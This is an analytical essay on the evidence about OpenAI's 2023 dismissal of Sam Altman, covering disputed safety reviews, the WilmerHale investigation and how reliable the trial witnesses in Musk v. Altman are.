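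Kwon could easily clear this up, but reports of Murati's testimony by Peters, Harrison Dupré and Khaleej Times include no comment from him, and the public knows his side only through Murati. He has reasons to stay out of it, since he is still a senior executive under Altman. A statement in Altman's favour would look like loyalty, and one against Altman would make Kwon's job very difficult.

The directors may have read an even stronger version. Eddy asked Sutskever whether he knew that Kwon had in fact been "disturbed" by his discussions with Altman, which suggests that the memo described Kwon that way. Sutskever answered that Murati had told him this and he believed it. The claim about Kwon's feelings had therefore passed from Kwon to Murati to Sutskever before it reached the directors. Murati's evidence about the facts is firsthand, but her impression of how Kwon felt about them is less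 reliable, and Sutskever's written account of that impression is less reliable still.

Sutskever also testified that he didn't know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the DSB. This is surprising, because he had included the episode in a document that argued for dismissing Altman. His remark about the importance of firsthand knowledge was about whether Altman had wanted this model reviewed.

Sutskever's ignorance weakens the charge less than it might seem, because the memo accused Altman of lying about a colleague's opinion, which he could have done whether or not the DSB reviewed the model. But Sutskever could not support the further idea that Altman was trying to avoid a review. Hao's article, in the extracts on Slashdot, says that shortly before his removal Altman was "seemingly trying to circumvent safety processes for expediency". That may well refer to GPT-4 Turbo, and a false claim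 that no review was necessary would have made it easier to skip one, but there is little evidence that this was Altman's motive.

Reasonable people at OpenAI could have disagreed openly about whether to review GPT-4 Turbo at all. thezvi, who thinks that Altman deserved to lose his job, writes that the decision not to use the DSB "was not crazy", and that the lie about the lawyer's opinion was the unacceptable part. If GPT-4 Turbo was mainly a cheaper way to run a model that people had been using since March, a second review might have found little. But developers who retrain a model to make it cheaper can change its behaviour in ways they didn't intend, and users can try new things with a model that reads much longer inputs.

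It is less obvious why anyone asked the lawyers, since whether a model needs testing is an engineering question. One explanation is that the reviews were part of OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, so skipping one might have broken the contract. This is speculation, though it would fit Hagey's description of the DSB as a joint body. If it is right, a false report of the legal department's view exposed OpenAI to a dispute with its main investor as well as any risk from the model.

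Murati's check worked because she had the standing to go straight to Kwon and the authority to send the model for review. The independent directors had neither advantage when dealing with management. Someone in her position who had trusted Altman a little more, or been a little busier that week, might have released the model on his word.

### Conflicting versions in court

Jurors heard incompatible accounts of whether GPT-4 Turbo had a safety review. On 6 May 2026, they watched Murati say she had made sure it did. On 7 May, according to The Mendocino Voice, Molo asked Schizer for his opinion on the assumption that Altman had released the model without one.

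Murati is the better authority on what happened. She was the chief technology officer and says she arranged the review herself, while Molo was describing what he hoped to prove. She was also a critic of Altman and had no obvious reason to invent a fact that makes the episode look less serious. The DSB could conceivably have looked at the model only after its release, which would make both versions partly right. But Murati says she sent it to the DSB to be safe, which makes more sense if the review came first.

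Schizer's view of the dishonesty still holds after the correction, because it did not depend on the model being unsafe. He could have said much the same about a false statement that a colleague caught in time. But the correction removes the release from Molo's version, and that was the part that sounded most alarming.

McCauley's deposition, which jurors also saw on 7 May, added to the confusion, at least as reported. According to *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, she said that Altman had wrongly claimed the legal department had told him GPT-4 Turbo didn't need a review by the DSB "before its launch in India". This appears to combine two incidents. The Indian test involved the original GPT-4, before March 2023, while the dispute over legal advice involved GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI announced that November. No other account mentions an Indian launch of GPT-4 Turbo. In covering Schizer's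 evidence, the same article treats Microsoft's test of GPT-4 as a separate complaint.

The mistake could be McCauley's or the reporter's. McCauley was speaking in 2025 about events at least two years old, and she had learned of at least one of them from other people. If the mistake is hers, both incidents could still have happened, but it would be a reason to rely on Murati for what Altman said about the lawyers and to use McCauley mainly for what the board knew.

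The merged version, in which Altman invents legal advice in order to make an unreviewed model available to the public, is also the most damaging. Murati's testimony supports the claim that he made a false statement about legal advice, and Hagey's reporting supports the claim that a test went ahead without review. Neither supports the combination, so a summary of the trial that presents it is joining two separate claims.

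### Carelessness or deceit

Beyond his general denials, Altman gives no account of these incidents in any of the detailed courtroom reports. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) described the central issue on his first day of testimony as whether either man could be trusted to put AI safety ahead of money and control, but the answer it quoted from Altman was about the charge that OpenAI had stolen a charity. He may have said more in his deposition. Sources, a technology newsletter, reported in January 2026 that the newly unsealed evidence included only partial depositions of Altman and most of the other main figures.

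Without Altman's explanation, the directors' case that he was deliberately deceitful depends heavily on the errors being repeated. He may have been careless about the feature approvals, unaware of the Indian test when the board met, and imprecise about what Kwon had told him. Each of these is believable, but all three together are harder to believe, especially because every known error made OpenAI's compliance look better, or the need for a review look smaller, than it was.

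Repeated incidents are weaker evidence of dishonesty if they have a common cause. Murati described a company in constant chaos, and Toner thought the DSB's own methods were slapdash at first. In such a company, an honest chief executive might often be wrong about which features had approval and which models needed it. The direction of the errors is also weaker evidence than it seems, because nobody would have complained to the directors if Altman had wrongly told them that a review was still outstanding.

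Two facts support the other side. Toner said that OpenAI had only a small number of formal safety processes, so three errors are a lot. The directors also learned of the incidents in different ways. Toner discovered the missing approvals, an employee mentioned the India incident, and Murati supplied the evidence on GPT-4 Turbo. A single hostile colleague could not have produced all of that, although the people who put it together had already begun to doubt Altman.

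"Deliberate" is also ambiguous. In the last column of the table below, it means that the speaker knew a statement was false and made it anyway. Robertson and colleagues list, among Murati's main complaints, that Altman told people what they wanted to hear. Someone with that habit may say that a review is finished, or that the lawyers are content, without planning to deceive anyone and without caring much whether it is true. For a director trying to oversee safety, the effect is about the same as that of a deliberate falsehood, but the table does not count it as one. "Likely" in the table means that the accounts support one conclusion but no participant's sworn description or public document confirms the details.

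| Incident | Did a release or test go ahead without a required review? | Did Altman leave someone misinformed? | Did he do so deliberately? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 features, winter 2022 | Not shown. Two features reportedly lacked approval when he spoke, but they may have received it later. | Likely. He reportedly told the directors that all three had approval. | Unknown. A mistaken briefing would explain it. |
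| GPT-4 test in India, before March 2023 | Likely. Microsoft ran the test. | Likely, by leaving the directors uninformed. | Unknown. It depends on what he knew when the board met. |
| GPT-4 Turbo, autumn 2023 | No, on Murati's sworn account. | Yes, on Murati's sworn account. He misinformed her about the legal advice. | Plausible but unproven. Kwon's exact words to him would go a long way towards settling it. |

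## The WilmerHale review and whether safety was a reason for the dismissal

WilmerHale's lawyers could have settled much of the argument over the three safety reviews. They had OpenAI's documents, could question executives who still worked there, and began within weeks of the dismissal, when memories were fresher than in any deposition. But OpenAI's summary of their findings doesn't mention the DSB, GPT-4 or any particular incident. OpenAI's directors later quoted its only sentence about safety against Toner and McCauley.

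### What WilmerHale found

The special committee, led by Taylor and Summers, hired WilmerHale in December 2023, and OpenAI published a summary of the firm's review on 8 March 2024. According to the summary, the lawyers read more than 30,000 documents and interviewed former directors, their advisers, OpenAI executives and others. They examined the complaints that had reached the old board and other issues they found themselves.

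Several of the findings favour the directors who dismissed Altman. WilmerHale concluded that their public statement of 17 November accurately described their decision and their reasons for it. It also found that they had acted within their "broad discretion", had believed that removing Altman would ease management problems inside the company, and had not expected to destabilise it. O'Brien and Hadero reported for the AP that Taylor told reporters the review had found the directors acted in good faith, although that phrase isn't in the written summary. If the directors' statement gave their real reasons, the suspicion that they were secretly acting for effective altruism or for Anthropic is much less plausible.

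Other findings favour Altman. WilmerHale found that the directors had acted on a shortened timetable, without warning the people most affected, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond. It also found that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

The central finding was that the dismissal resulted from "a breakdown in the relationship and loss of trust" between Altman and the board. Gerut (2024) pointed out in *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* that OpenAI did not explain what had caused the loss of trust. The summary is compatible with Altman lying to the directors, the directors misunderstanding him, or colleagues passing on unfair stories about him.

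The directors had said publicly that Altman was not consistently candid, and WilmerHale found that this was why they dismissed him. OpenAI published no finding on whether they were right about him.

"Did not mandate removal" is also a weaker finding than it sounds, because very little obliges a board to dismiss its chief executive. Gerut took it to mean that the board should not have fired Altman, and The Decoder wrote that the law firm had "cleared" him. But WilmerHale could have reached this finding even if it had found that Altman lied to the board. Boards sometimes keep a chief executive who has misled them because they think losing him would be worse. The finding that the directors acted within their discretion is similarly weak, because they could have dismissed Altman for almost any honest reason.

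OpenAI's directors, not the lawyers, endorsed Altman. After hearing the findings, the special committee recommended that the board endorse his return, and Taylor announced that the board had "unanimously concluded" that Altman and Brockman were the right leaders. The board then consisted of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, so the unanimous decision presumably included D'Angelo, who had voted to remove Altman four months earlier. He had received the Sutskever memo and knew the old board's case firsthand. His support is good evidence for Altman, but it isn't conclusive, because the alternative by then was to reopen a crisis in which the company had nearly lost most of its staff.

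### Findings without a report

Shear (2023) promised, on becoming interim chief executive, to hire an independent investigator who would "generate a full report". When OpenAI published only a summary, Toner and McCauley complained that the company had not shared the report, and journalists also assumed that one existed.

In an interview about the investigation he and Andrew Marantz published in April 2026, The Verge's *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, Farrow said they had confirmed that WilmerHale gave its findings only in oral briefings. Tech Brew's coverage of the investigation also reported that the inquiry produced no written report. Farrow compared this with WilmerHale's work on Enron and WorldCom, which led to published reports of hundreds of pages, and said that many legal experts he spoke to found the difference extraordinary. The comparison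 is a little unfair, because Enron and WorldCom were public companies that had collapsed in accounting scandals, while OpenAI was private and still in business. But OpenAI was also controlled by a charity with a public mission, and its employees had nearly lost their company over the events in question.

Lawyers involved in the review have called it independent and careful, and one director saw no need for a written report. Companies have an ordinary reason to avoid written reports, since opposing lawyers may obtain them. Musk sued OpenAI in February 2024, shortly before the review ended.

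Even if caution about lawsuits explains the decision, the decision left later directors dependent on what a few people remembered. Farrow told The Verge that when he asked whether anyone besides the two directors overseeing the inquiry had been briefed, Altman said he believed everyone who joined the board afterwards had. A person with direct knowledge told Farrow that this was a lie. Farrow thought it appeared untrue, but allowed that Altman might have been misinformed. The public can't weigh an unnamed source's word against Altman's, but if the source is right, at least some of the newer directors have been supervising Altman without hearing what the investigators found about him. The board also lost one of the two men who oversaw the inquiry when Summers left in November 2025, after lawmakers released his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, according to *Larry Summers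 steps down from OpenAI board over Epstein ties* (Metz, 2025).

Farrow also described Taylor and Summers as directors whom Altman had "helped install". That fits Altman's testimony that he wanted a board that would work with him, and when Altman returned, Fortune (2023) wrote that he had "secured a more favorable board". Taylor also had a business connection to OpenAI. His start-up, Sierra, used the company's technology in its chatbots, as O'Brien and Hadero noted. *An OA update*, a commentary posted online in early 2024, quotes another complaint, from the journalist Eric Newcomer, who found it odd that OpenAI's press office was making very pro-Altman statements while the board was still investigating him.

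None of this shows that WilmerHale went easy on Altman. He did not fully control the choice of board members, since D'Angelo stayed and Microsoft rejected some candidates. According to Farrow, the departing directors had demanded the inquiry as a condition of leaving. Sutskever, who had written the longest case against Altman, testified in 2025 that he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers. His answer deserves some weight, but it was only about the two men. Although the investigators had interviewed him, he couldn't remember the firm's name, and when OpenAI's lawyer asked about the integrity of the investigation, he said he had been "too removed from those procedures" to judge.

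WilmerHale also heard from the directors who had lost their seats. On the day the summary came out, Toner and McCauley said they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable". The lawyers may have rejected those charges, or accepted some of them and still thought the board was free to keep Altman. A written report would have had to make clear which, at least to the directors who read it.

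OpenAI announced several reforms along with the summary, including a stricter conflict-of-interest policy, an anonymous whistleblower hotline and new board committees. The first two fit the old board's troubles over the Startup Fund and the Indian test, but companies adopt such measures after almost any governance scandal, so they are weak evidence of what WilmerHale found. None of the listed reforms dealt with safety reviews of OpenAI's models. The company set up a safety and security committee, led by directors, at the end of May 2024.

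### The breakthrough rumour

The directors' silence in November 2023 encouraged people to imagine that something alarming had happened in the laboratory. Altman had recently told a conference that he had been "in the room" when researchers pushed forward the "frontier of discovery". According to the New Statesman (2023), some people took this to mean that the technology was advancing worryingly fast. A frightening discovery would have explained the directors' haste.

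There is good evidence against the rumour. When Toner left the board, she wrote that the decision was about the board's "ability to effectively supervise the company" and that the directors "were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work", Fortune reported. WilmerHale also ruled out the pace of development as a reason. Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year, so a discovery that autumn can't have given him the idea. The parts of his memo that lawyers went through at his deposition don't describe any research result.

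The directors could still have worried about where the research was heading. Sutskever reportedly thought AGI was close and didn't want Altman in charge of it, but he could have had that worry without a sudden breakthrough. A director who expected much more powerful systems within a few years might well have wanted a more trustworthy chief executive before they arrived.

In a postscript to his statement of 20 November, Shear wrote that he had checked the directors' reasoning before taking the job. He said they had not removed Altman over "any specific disagreement on safety" and that their reasoning was "completely different from that". He added that he would not have taken the job without the board's support for selling OpenAI's models.

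Some readers noticed the word "specific" and asked why Shear didn't simply say that safety had played no part at all, if that was the case. The question is reasonable, but he was writing at one in the morning after a day of meetings, and the rest of his sentence suggests that safety played no part. In a later interview he said more broadly that he saw no significant difference between Altman and the directors on how dangerous AI was or how soon it would arrive. He also said that he couldn't know what anyone was thinking.

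Shear got his information from the directors, so he is a secondhand witness to their motives. His statement is still useful because the directors gave him this explanation while they ran OpenAI, before WilmerHale had questioned them and before Musk had sued. The New York Times' *OpenAI board stands by decision to force Sam Altman out* reported that on that same Sunday night they sent staff a memo standing by the dismissal. They had a reason to play down safety, because they were trying to recruit a chief executive and keep employees who feared that the board wanted to stop their work. But Toner gave much the same explanation after she had left the board and no longer needed to recruit anyone.

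### Product danger, oversight and honesty

Shear was referring to a disagreement over safety, such as a dispute over whether a model was ready for release. Toner complained in 2024 that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. These are different issues, because a chief executive can misinform a board about whether a model has been tested even if they agree on how safe it must be.

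The argument over whether the dismissal was "about safety" runs together three complaints that a board might have about its chief executive.

- Danger in a product. The directors believe that a model could seriously harm people and that the company should withdraw it or hold it back.
- The board's ability to oversee safety. The directors may think that every current model is harmless, but they can't rely on what they hear about how the company tests them.
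- Honesty in general. The directors no longer believe the chief executive, whether he is talking about safety, money or a colleague's opinion.

Suppose an airline's chief executive tells his board that engineers have inspected three aircraft when they have inspected only one. All three may be safe to fly. If the directors fire him for this, they are acting on a concern about how the airline handles safety, not on a belief that the aircraft are dangerous. They would also have reason to doubt what he told them about the airline's finances.

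Toner and McCauley do not say, in their public explanations or the testimony reported from the trial, that they dismissed Altman because an OpenAI product was too dangerous to sell. Sutskever did not say so in his deposition either. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, argues in *Disturbing and misleading efforts to defame Helen Toner through misdirection* that the directors agreed to restore Altman because they did not see a safety problem serious enough to require the end of the company. Directors who thought that one of OpenAI's models was about to cause a disaster would have been much less likely to agree to his return.

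Former directors Toner and McCauley wrote in *The Economist* that Altman's behaviour had "undermined the board’s oversight of key decisions and internal safety protocols" (quoted in The Decoder). McCauley later agreed under oath that three incidents involving safety reviews had contributed to the dismissal. Toner made a broader complaint about honesty in her May 2024 interview, saying that all four directors had concluded that they "just couldn't believe things that Sam was telling us" (quoted in Fortune, 2024). That complaint covers the Startup Fund and the dispute over McCauley's opinion as well as the safety reviews.

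WilmerHale found that the board's decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security". If "product safety" means danger in a product, the finding is consistent with everything the former directors have said. It would contradict their accounts only if the phrase also covered false reports about safety reviews, and then either WilmerHale or McCauley would have to be wrong about why the board acted.

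The narrower meaning fits the rest of the summary better. WilmerHale accepted the directors' original statement as an accurate account of their reasons. In it, they said that Altman's lack of candour had hindered the board in carrying out its responsibilities. Given OpenAI's mission, those responsibilities plainly included safety. The sentence about product safety also rules out concerns about the pace of development, OpenAI's finances and its statements to "investors, customers, or business partners". That list would have reassured investors and customers, but it omits statements to the board, which were what the directors had complained about.

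A sceptic could object that the directors added safety to their explanation later. Their announcement in November 2023 didn't mention it, and neither did the few lines from Toner and McCauley that the AP quoted in March 2024. Toner made her accusation about safety processes only that May. By then OpenAI's critics were very interested in safety, and directors who had lost a power struggle had an incentive to present the dispute as a matter of principle.

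The Sutskever memo is the best answer to this objection. Its section on the DSB reached the independent directors before they voted, so they had received at least one complaint about a safety review. The memo doesn't show how much that complaint influenced their decision. The DSB section was one of several, and Murati, who supplied the screenshots for it, has described her own criticism of Altman as entirely about management.

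Safety was a reason for the dismissal in that the directors doubted what Altman told them about it, though they probably did not fear a particular product. It is harder to say whether their doubts about safety reviews were decisive. Toner has said that there was no single cause. OpenAI's mission gave the directors a reason to treat false statements about safety as especially serious, but they might have dismissed Altman even if every disputed statement had been about money or board seats.

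### Taylor and Summers reply

On 30 May 2024, four days after Toner and McCauley's article appeared, Taylor and Summers answered it in *The Economist*. They did not accept its claims about events at OpenAI. They wrote that both women had given the review "ample input" and that the committee had considered it carefully.

They wrote that the review had "rejected the idea that any kind of ai safety concern necessitated" replacing Altman. To support this, they quoted the sentence about product safety from OpenAI's summary.

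That sentence doesn't support so broad a claim. WilmerHale had ruled out concerns about "product safety or security" as the source of the decision. Taylor and Summers extended this to "any kind" of AI safety concern, which would include the board's inability to find out whether reviews had taken place. They also shifted the question from why the directors acted to whether they had to act. Toner and McCauley defended the dismissal by pointing to the board's duty to "provide independent oversight and protect the company's public-interest mission" (Kachwala, 2024, *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members*). They had not argued that a safety emergency left them no choice.

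Taylor and Summers could have used the same summary to argue, more convincingly, that WilmerHale had heard all the complaints, including those about safety reviews, and had concluded that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. That would have conceded that there were complaints about safety reviews. Marcus doubted that their essay was written in good faith. A kinder explanation is that two directors defending their company paraphrased a lawyer's careful sentence too loosely. Either way, readers of *The Economist* had no report in which to check what WilmerHale had concluded about the safety reviews.

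They also repeated Altman's explanation of the ChatGPT launch, which doesn't contradict Toner's complaint that nobody had told the board.

Their strongest evidence was their own experience. They wrote that in six months of "nearly daily contact with the company" they had found Altman "highly forthcoming on all relevant issues". The two had far more contact with OpenAI than an ordinary outside director would, and their account bears on whether the board was right to keep him. It is much weaker evidence about his conduct in 2022 and 2023, because a chief executive who has just lost his job over a lack of candour has every reason to be open with the directors who replace his accusers. He may also have withheld things without their noticing. By Toner's account, the old directors took years to stop believing him.

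Taylor and Summers ended that part of their reply by saying they regretted that Toner "continues to revisit issues" that the review had thoroughly examined. Toner was a witness in the review, but OpenAI had told her no more than it told the public about how the lawyers assessed her evidence.

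## How far the witnesses can be relied on

Neither WilmerHale's lawyers nor the jurors in *Musk v. Altman* told the public which witnesses they believed, so readers have to weigh the accounts for themselves. Judge Gonzalez Rogers said during the trial that it "boils down to who the jurors are going to believe", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026), but the jurors decided only that Musk had sued too late.

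The judge also weighed some of the evidence in March 2026, when the two sides argued over what jurors could hear. In *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, she excluded two of the most quoted accounts of the dismissal.

The judge excluded Keach Hagey's *Wall Street Journal* article, the main source for the first two disputed safety reviews, as hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered as proof of what it asserts. Nobody who wrote the article was going to testify. She also excluded the law firm WilmerHale's findings. According to PYMNTS, a business news site, Musk objected that OpenAI would present a one-sided summary and that jurors might defer to a prominent law firm instead of judging the facts. OpenAI's witnesses could say that the company had consulted lawyers, but not that it had relied on an independent investigation. The judge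 did allow questions about Toner and McCauley's *Economist* article, because the two women had written it and could testify about it.

Historians can still use the excluded accounts, but the judge's worry that nobody could question the people behind them is a good reason to trust them less.

### Four tests

To judge an account, it helps to know whether the witness gave it under oath, whether they saw or heard the event themselves, whether anyone recorded the event at the time, and what the witness stood to gain or lose.

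Testifying under oath makes lying riskier, because perjury is a crime. But it doesn't prevent honest mistakes, and a witness can always say he doesn't remember, as Sutskever often did. Records from 2023 have the advantage that their writers didn't yet know how the crisis would end or who would sue whom.

| Account | Sworn? | Firsthand? | Recorded at the time? | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
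| Toner | Yes, in her deposition. Her 2024 interview and article were unsworn. | Yes, on what Altman told the board. No, on most events inside the company. | Partly. The directors' statements in November 2023 contain the general complaint but no incidents. | She lost her seat and has a decision to defend. |
| McCauley | Yes, in her deposition. | Yes, on board meetings and her own opinion of Toner. Partly secondhand on the company's culture. | Partly, in the same statements. | She lost her seat and has a decision to defend. |
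| Sutskever | Yes, in his deposition and at the trial. | Yes, on Altman's promises about research. No, on GPT-4 Turbo or Y Combinator. | Yes, in his memo. | He owns OpenAI shares worth billions and runs a rival company. |
| Murati | Yes, in her deposition. | Yes, on what Altman and Kwon told her. | Yes, in her 2022 complaints, her screenshots and her texts. | She runs a rival company and has to explain why she changed sides. |
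| Altman | Yes, at the trial. | Yes, on what he said and meant. | Partly. His texts cover the weekend after the dismissal, not the safety reviews. | He was a defendant and could have lost his job. |
| OpenAI's summary of the WilmerHale review | No. | No. OpenAI was reporting what lawyers had concluded from documents and other people's accounts. | No. OpenAI wrote it almost four months later, though the lawyers had older documents. | OpenAI published it while endorsing Altman. |

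Murati's account is the most reliable, at least on GPT-4 Turbo, because she described under oath a conversation she had taken part in and had already sent Sutskever screenshots about it in 2023. OpenAI's summary could draw on far more evidence than any single witness had, but it is the least reliable because outsiders can't see how that evidence was used.

Not all of the oldest documents count against Altman. In her written complaints of September 2022, Murati told him that she often heard him say two things that seemed to conflict: that the company wasn't moving fast enough or somebody was failing, and that he didn't know what was going on and might be wrong. She advised him to "get informed", Field reports. A chief executive who admits that he doesn't know what is going on could easily misinform his board without meaning to. That winter, by Hagey's account, Altman told the directors that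 three GPT-4 features had safety approval when only one did.

Another document from the time supports Toner and McCauley. On 19 November 2023, two days after the dismissal, the directors said in a statement that Altman's "lack of transparency in his interactions with the board" had undermined their ability to supervise the company. They gave no examples, so the statement doesn't confirm any particular incident, but it shows that they were already complaining about oversight that weekend, months before their public dispute with Taylor and Summers.

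### What each side stood to gain or lose

Sutskever has the largest known financial interest among Altman's critics. At his deposition in October 2025, he said he still had a stake in OpenAI and that its value had risen since he left, but his lawyer told him not to give a figure. A magistrate judge then ordered him to be deposed again about the stake, according to MLex's *OpenAI co-founder must turn over secretive 'Brockman memo,' US judge says* (2025). The MLex summary wrongly calls Brockman the author of the memo about him. At the trial, Sutskever said the stake was worth about $7 billion, up from about $5 billion in November 2025, Reuters reported.

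With a stake that size, Sutskever would lose about $70 million if OpenAI's value fell by one percent. He also thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers, because he didn't know who else would be. Companies often cover former directors' legal costs, and he said nobody at OpenAI had told him to hire those lawyers, so the payment would be weak evidence that OpenAI influenced him. Still, his stake and his belief that OpenAI was paying his lawyers both gave him reason to go easy on the company.

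Sutskever had a reason to portray OpenAI unfavorably. He founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, and anything that makes OpenAI less attractive to researchers or investors could help his company. Murati has a similar interest as the head of Thinking Machines Lab, as Harrison Dupré (2026) notes in *Under Threat of Perjury*. Even if both are honest, having left to build competitors may make them remember OpenAI slightly less favorably.

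As independent directors, Toner and McCauley held no equity in OpenAI, but they did have reputations to protect. Their decision to fire Altman nearly destroyed the company and cost them their seats, and it looks much better if he really was deceiving them. Toner also knew that he had tried to push her off the board.

Altman had more to lose than any of the other witnesses, because Musk was asking the court to remove him from his job. Musk's lawyers also cross-examined Altman about his stakes in companies that deal with OpenAI, including the payments firm Stripe, the chip start-up Cerebras and the fusion company Helion, according to Axios. Altman testified, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson." That is hardly evidence either way, since a defendant would say it whether or not it was true.

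Musk owned a direct competitor, xAI, and wanted to keep evidence about its business and its February 2025 bid for OpenAI's assets away from the jury. Judge Gonzalez Rogers largely refused, because his "credibility and potential financial incentives are directly at issue". She also allowed questions about his relationship with Shivon Zilis, the former director who testified about the board's anger over ChatGPT. The judge thought the relationship was highly relevant to Zilis's credibility and to her role as a conduit between Musk and OpenAI. OpenAI's lawyers had found a text that Zilis sent Altman on the day he lost his job, saying that she hoped he was OK and that she had no idea what was going on. The text doesn't contradict her testimony, but it reads as if she hadn't expected his removal.

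Musk's lawyers chose much of what jurors saw of the former directors, and they wanted the clips that made Altman look worst. But OpenAI finished its own case with other parts of McCauley's and Murati's depositions, The American Bazaar (2026) reported, to show that the company's leaders had thought huge outside investment was necessary. That testimony hurt Musk, who was accusing OpenAI of betraying its charitable purpose by going commercial, so the two women evidently hadn't shaped everything they said to suit his side.

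### Testimony against interest

A statement is more believable if it could get the speaker into trouble, because people lie far more often to avoid trouble than to invite it. Several of the most useful statements about the crisis were risky for the speaker in this way, and they don't all favour the same side.

Sutskever confirmed in court that he had described a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman, even though he owned about $7 billion of OpenAI, which Altman runs. WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster* describes him as coming to OpenAI's defence in the same testimony. If he had wanted only to protect his shares, he could have said that he had been upset in 2023 and now saw things differently. He also has a competing company, where he might gain back some of what he lost on OpenAI, but that gain would be speculative, whereas the loss on his shares would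 be direct.

His criticism of the old board is harder to classify. Saying that the process "was rushed" helped OpenAI, and therefore the value of his shares. But he had voted for the dismissal, so the criticism also reflected badly on him, which makes it fairly believable.

 

Toner hurt her own case by making concessions about the board's process and by testifying that she wasn't surprised to learn of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. A witness trying only to make Altman look bad would have claimed to be shocked.

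Murati had a commercial reason to present OpenAI as neglecting safety, but her statements make the story less alarming. She called her concerns "completely management related" and said that GPT-4 Turbo had gone through a safety review.

OpenAI made one admission in its summary of the WilmerHale review, which includes the finding that the old board's announcement accurately described why it dismissed Altman. The company had just endorsed him and would have benefited more from a finding that his accusers had hidden their real motives.

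Altman conceded much less. According to Bloomberg, he confirmed that he has an indirect interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator, although he had told the Senate that he had no equity. The detailed reports of his testimony include no comparable admission about what he told the directors, so his denials rest on his word alone, though they may still be true.

### When several accounts have one source

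Four former colleagues testified under oath and accused Altman of dishonesty, and books and newspapers have repeated many of the same stories. Having many accounts adds less support if several of them originated with one person.

Some arithmetic makes the difference clear. The numbers here are purely illustrative, since nobody has measured how reliable these witnesses are. Suppose a reader starts with even odds, 1 to 1, that a particular charge against Altman is true. Suppose also that each account is three times likelier to appear if the charge is true than if it is false. Each independent account then multiplies the odds by three:

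1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27

Three independent accounts give odds of 27 to 1, or a probability of 27/28, about 96 percent. Now suppose that two of the witnesses are only repeating what the other one told them. They would say the same thing whether or not the charge was true, so they leave the odds where they were:

1 × 3 × 1 × 1 = 3

The odds that the charge is true are now 3 to 1. The reader has heard it three times in both cases, but in the second case there is a one in four chance that it is false.

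The gap is wider for a reader who starts out doubtful. If the reader initially gives the charge a 20 percent probability (odds of 1 to 4), three independent accounts raise it to about 87 percent. Three accounts from one source raise it only to about 43 percent, so the reader should still think the charge is probably false.

The GPT-4 Turbo episode is the clearest real example of one person's account reaching the board by more than one route. Before the vote, the independent directors had talked to Murati, read about the episode in the Sutskever memo and seen screenshots. Sutskever had the story from Murati, so the memo repeated her account, though the directors could easily have taken all three as separate evidence. The screenshots may be an exception if one of them shows Altman himself writing that the legal department had cleared the model, because that would be evidence of what he said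 even for someone who distrusts Murati. A screenshot that shows only Murati describing the conversation to a colleague would still be her account.

Sutskever repeated Murati's story without checking it, so his agreement is very weak evidence that it's true. It is still some evidence, because he had worked closely with both her and Altman and would probably have noticed if the story had seemed out of character.

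McCauley's testimony on the safety reviews may also be less independent than it looks. Musk's lawyers questioned her about Hagey's article and read passages from it into the deposition. In her order, Judge Gonzalez Rogers excluded the answers that incorporated or responded to those passages. She did not say which incidents they concerned, but if McCauley was confirming the three safety reviews as Hagey had described them, her testimony depends partly on the article. McCauley or Toner may also have been one of Hagey's sources, in which case the lawyers were asking McCauley about an account that had come from one of the directors.

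The cuts might explain the confused report that GPT-4 Turbo had skipped a review before a launch in India. Lawyers who had to remove some questions and answers could have merged two incidents in the clip shown to jurors. This is only a guess, which the full transcript would confirm or rule out.

Lawyers for Musk and for OpenAI also asked Sutskever about the article, and his answers were more informative. He testified that he wasn't familiar with it, hadn't spoken to Hagey and didn't know who had. He then confirmed part of her account but corrected her claim that he had expected employees to cheer. Since he apparently wasn't her source and was willing to correct her, his testimony gives real support to the part he confirmed.

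Unnamed sources create the same difficulty. By the end of 2023, several publications, all citing such sources, had reported that Altman misrepresented McCauley's opinion of Toner. *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show* pointed out that all of these accounts could have come from Toner and McCauley.

Altman's supporters double-count too. The same evaluation counted at least five OpenAI directors, and probably Microsoft's Nadella, as having read WilmerHale's report and still wanting Altman in charge. It later emerged that there was no written report. Even if all six had heard the findings, they would have been relying on one investigation, so their support would count as one favourable judgment. Taylor and Summers could add what they had seen of Altman since his return, but they joined the board only after the dismissal.

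### Accounts that began separately

Some of the evidence against Altman comes from separate sources. McCauley knows what she thought of Toner without relying on Murati or Sutskever. Sutskever heard Altman's promises about who would run research. Murati heard what Altman said about the lawyers and then what Kwon said.

The directors also knew some things firsthand from board meetings. They knew that nobody had told them about ChatGPT, and they heard whatever Altman said about the three GPT-4 features. They learned of the Indian test from an employee. They learned from an email exchange that Altman owned the Startup Fund, so there should be a written record.

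These accounts describe different events, so they support each other mainly on the broader charge that Altman often told people things that weren't true. That charge has several independent witnesses, while most of the individual incidents have one or two. McCauley's evidence about Toner, for example, supports the broader charge but isn't direct evidence that Altman misreported a lawyer's advice.

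The witnesses were not completely independent even on the broader charge. They compared their experiences in the autumn of 2023, and hearing other people's stories of deception may change how a person remembers their own conversations. Murati's 2022 complaints and the board's emails about the fund are valuable partly because they are less likely to have this problem.

The way the witnesses were selected is another reason for caution. Any chief executive will have disappointed some colleagues, and Musk's lawyers looked for the ones Altman had disappointed. Hundreds of people who found him honest would have had no reason to write a memo about it. But the critics here were the chief scientist, the chief technology officer and two of the three independent directors, all of whom had to rely on what Altman told them. McCauley described the directors' position in her deposition: "We had real doubts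 that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

### What is still not public

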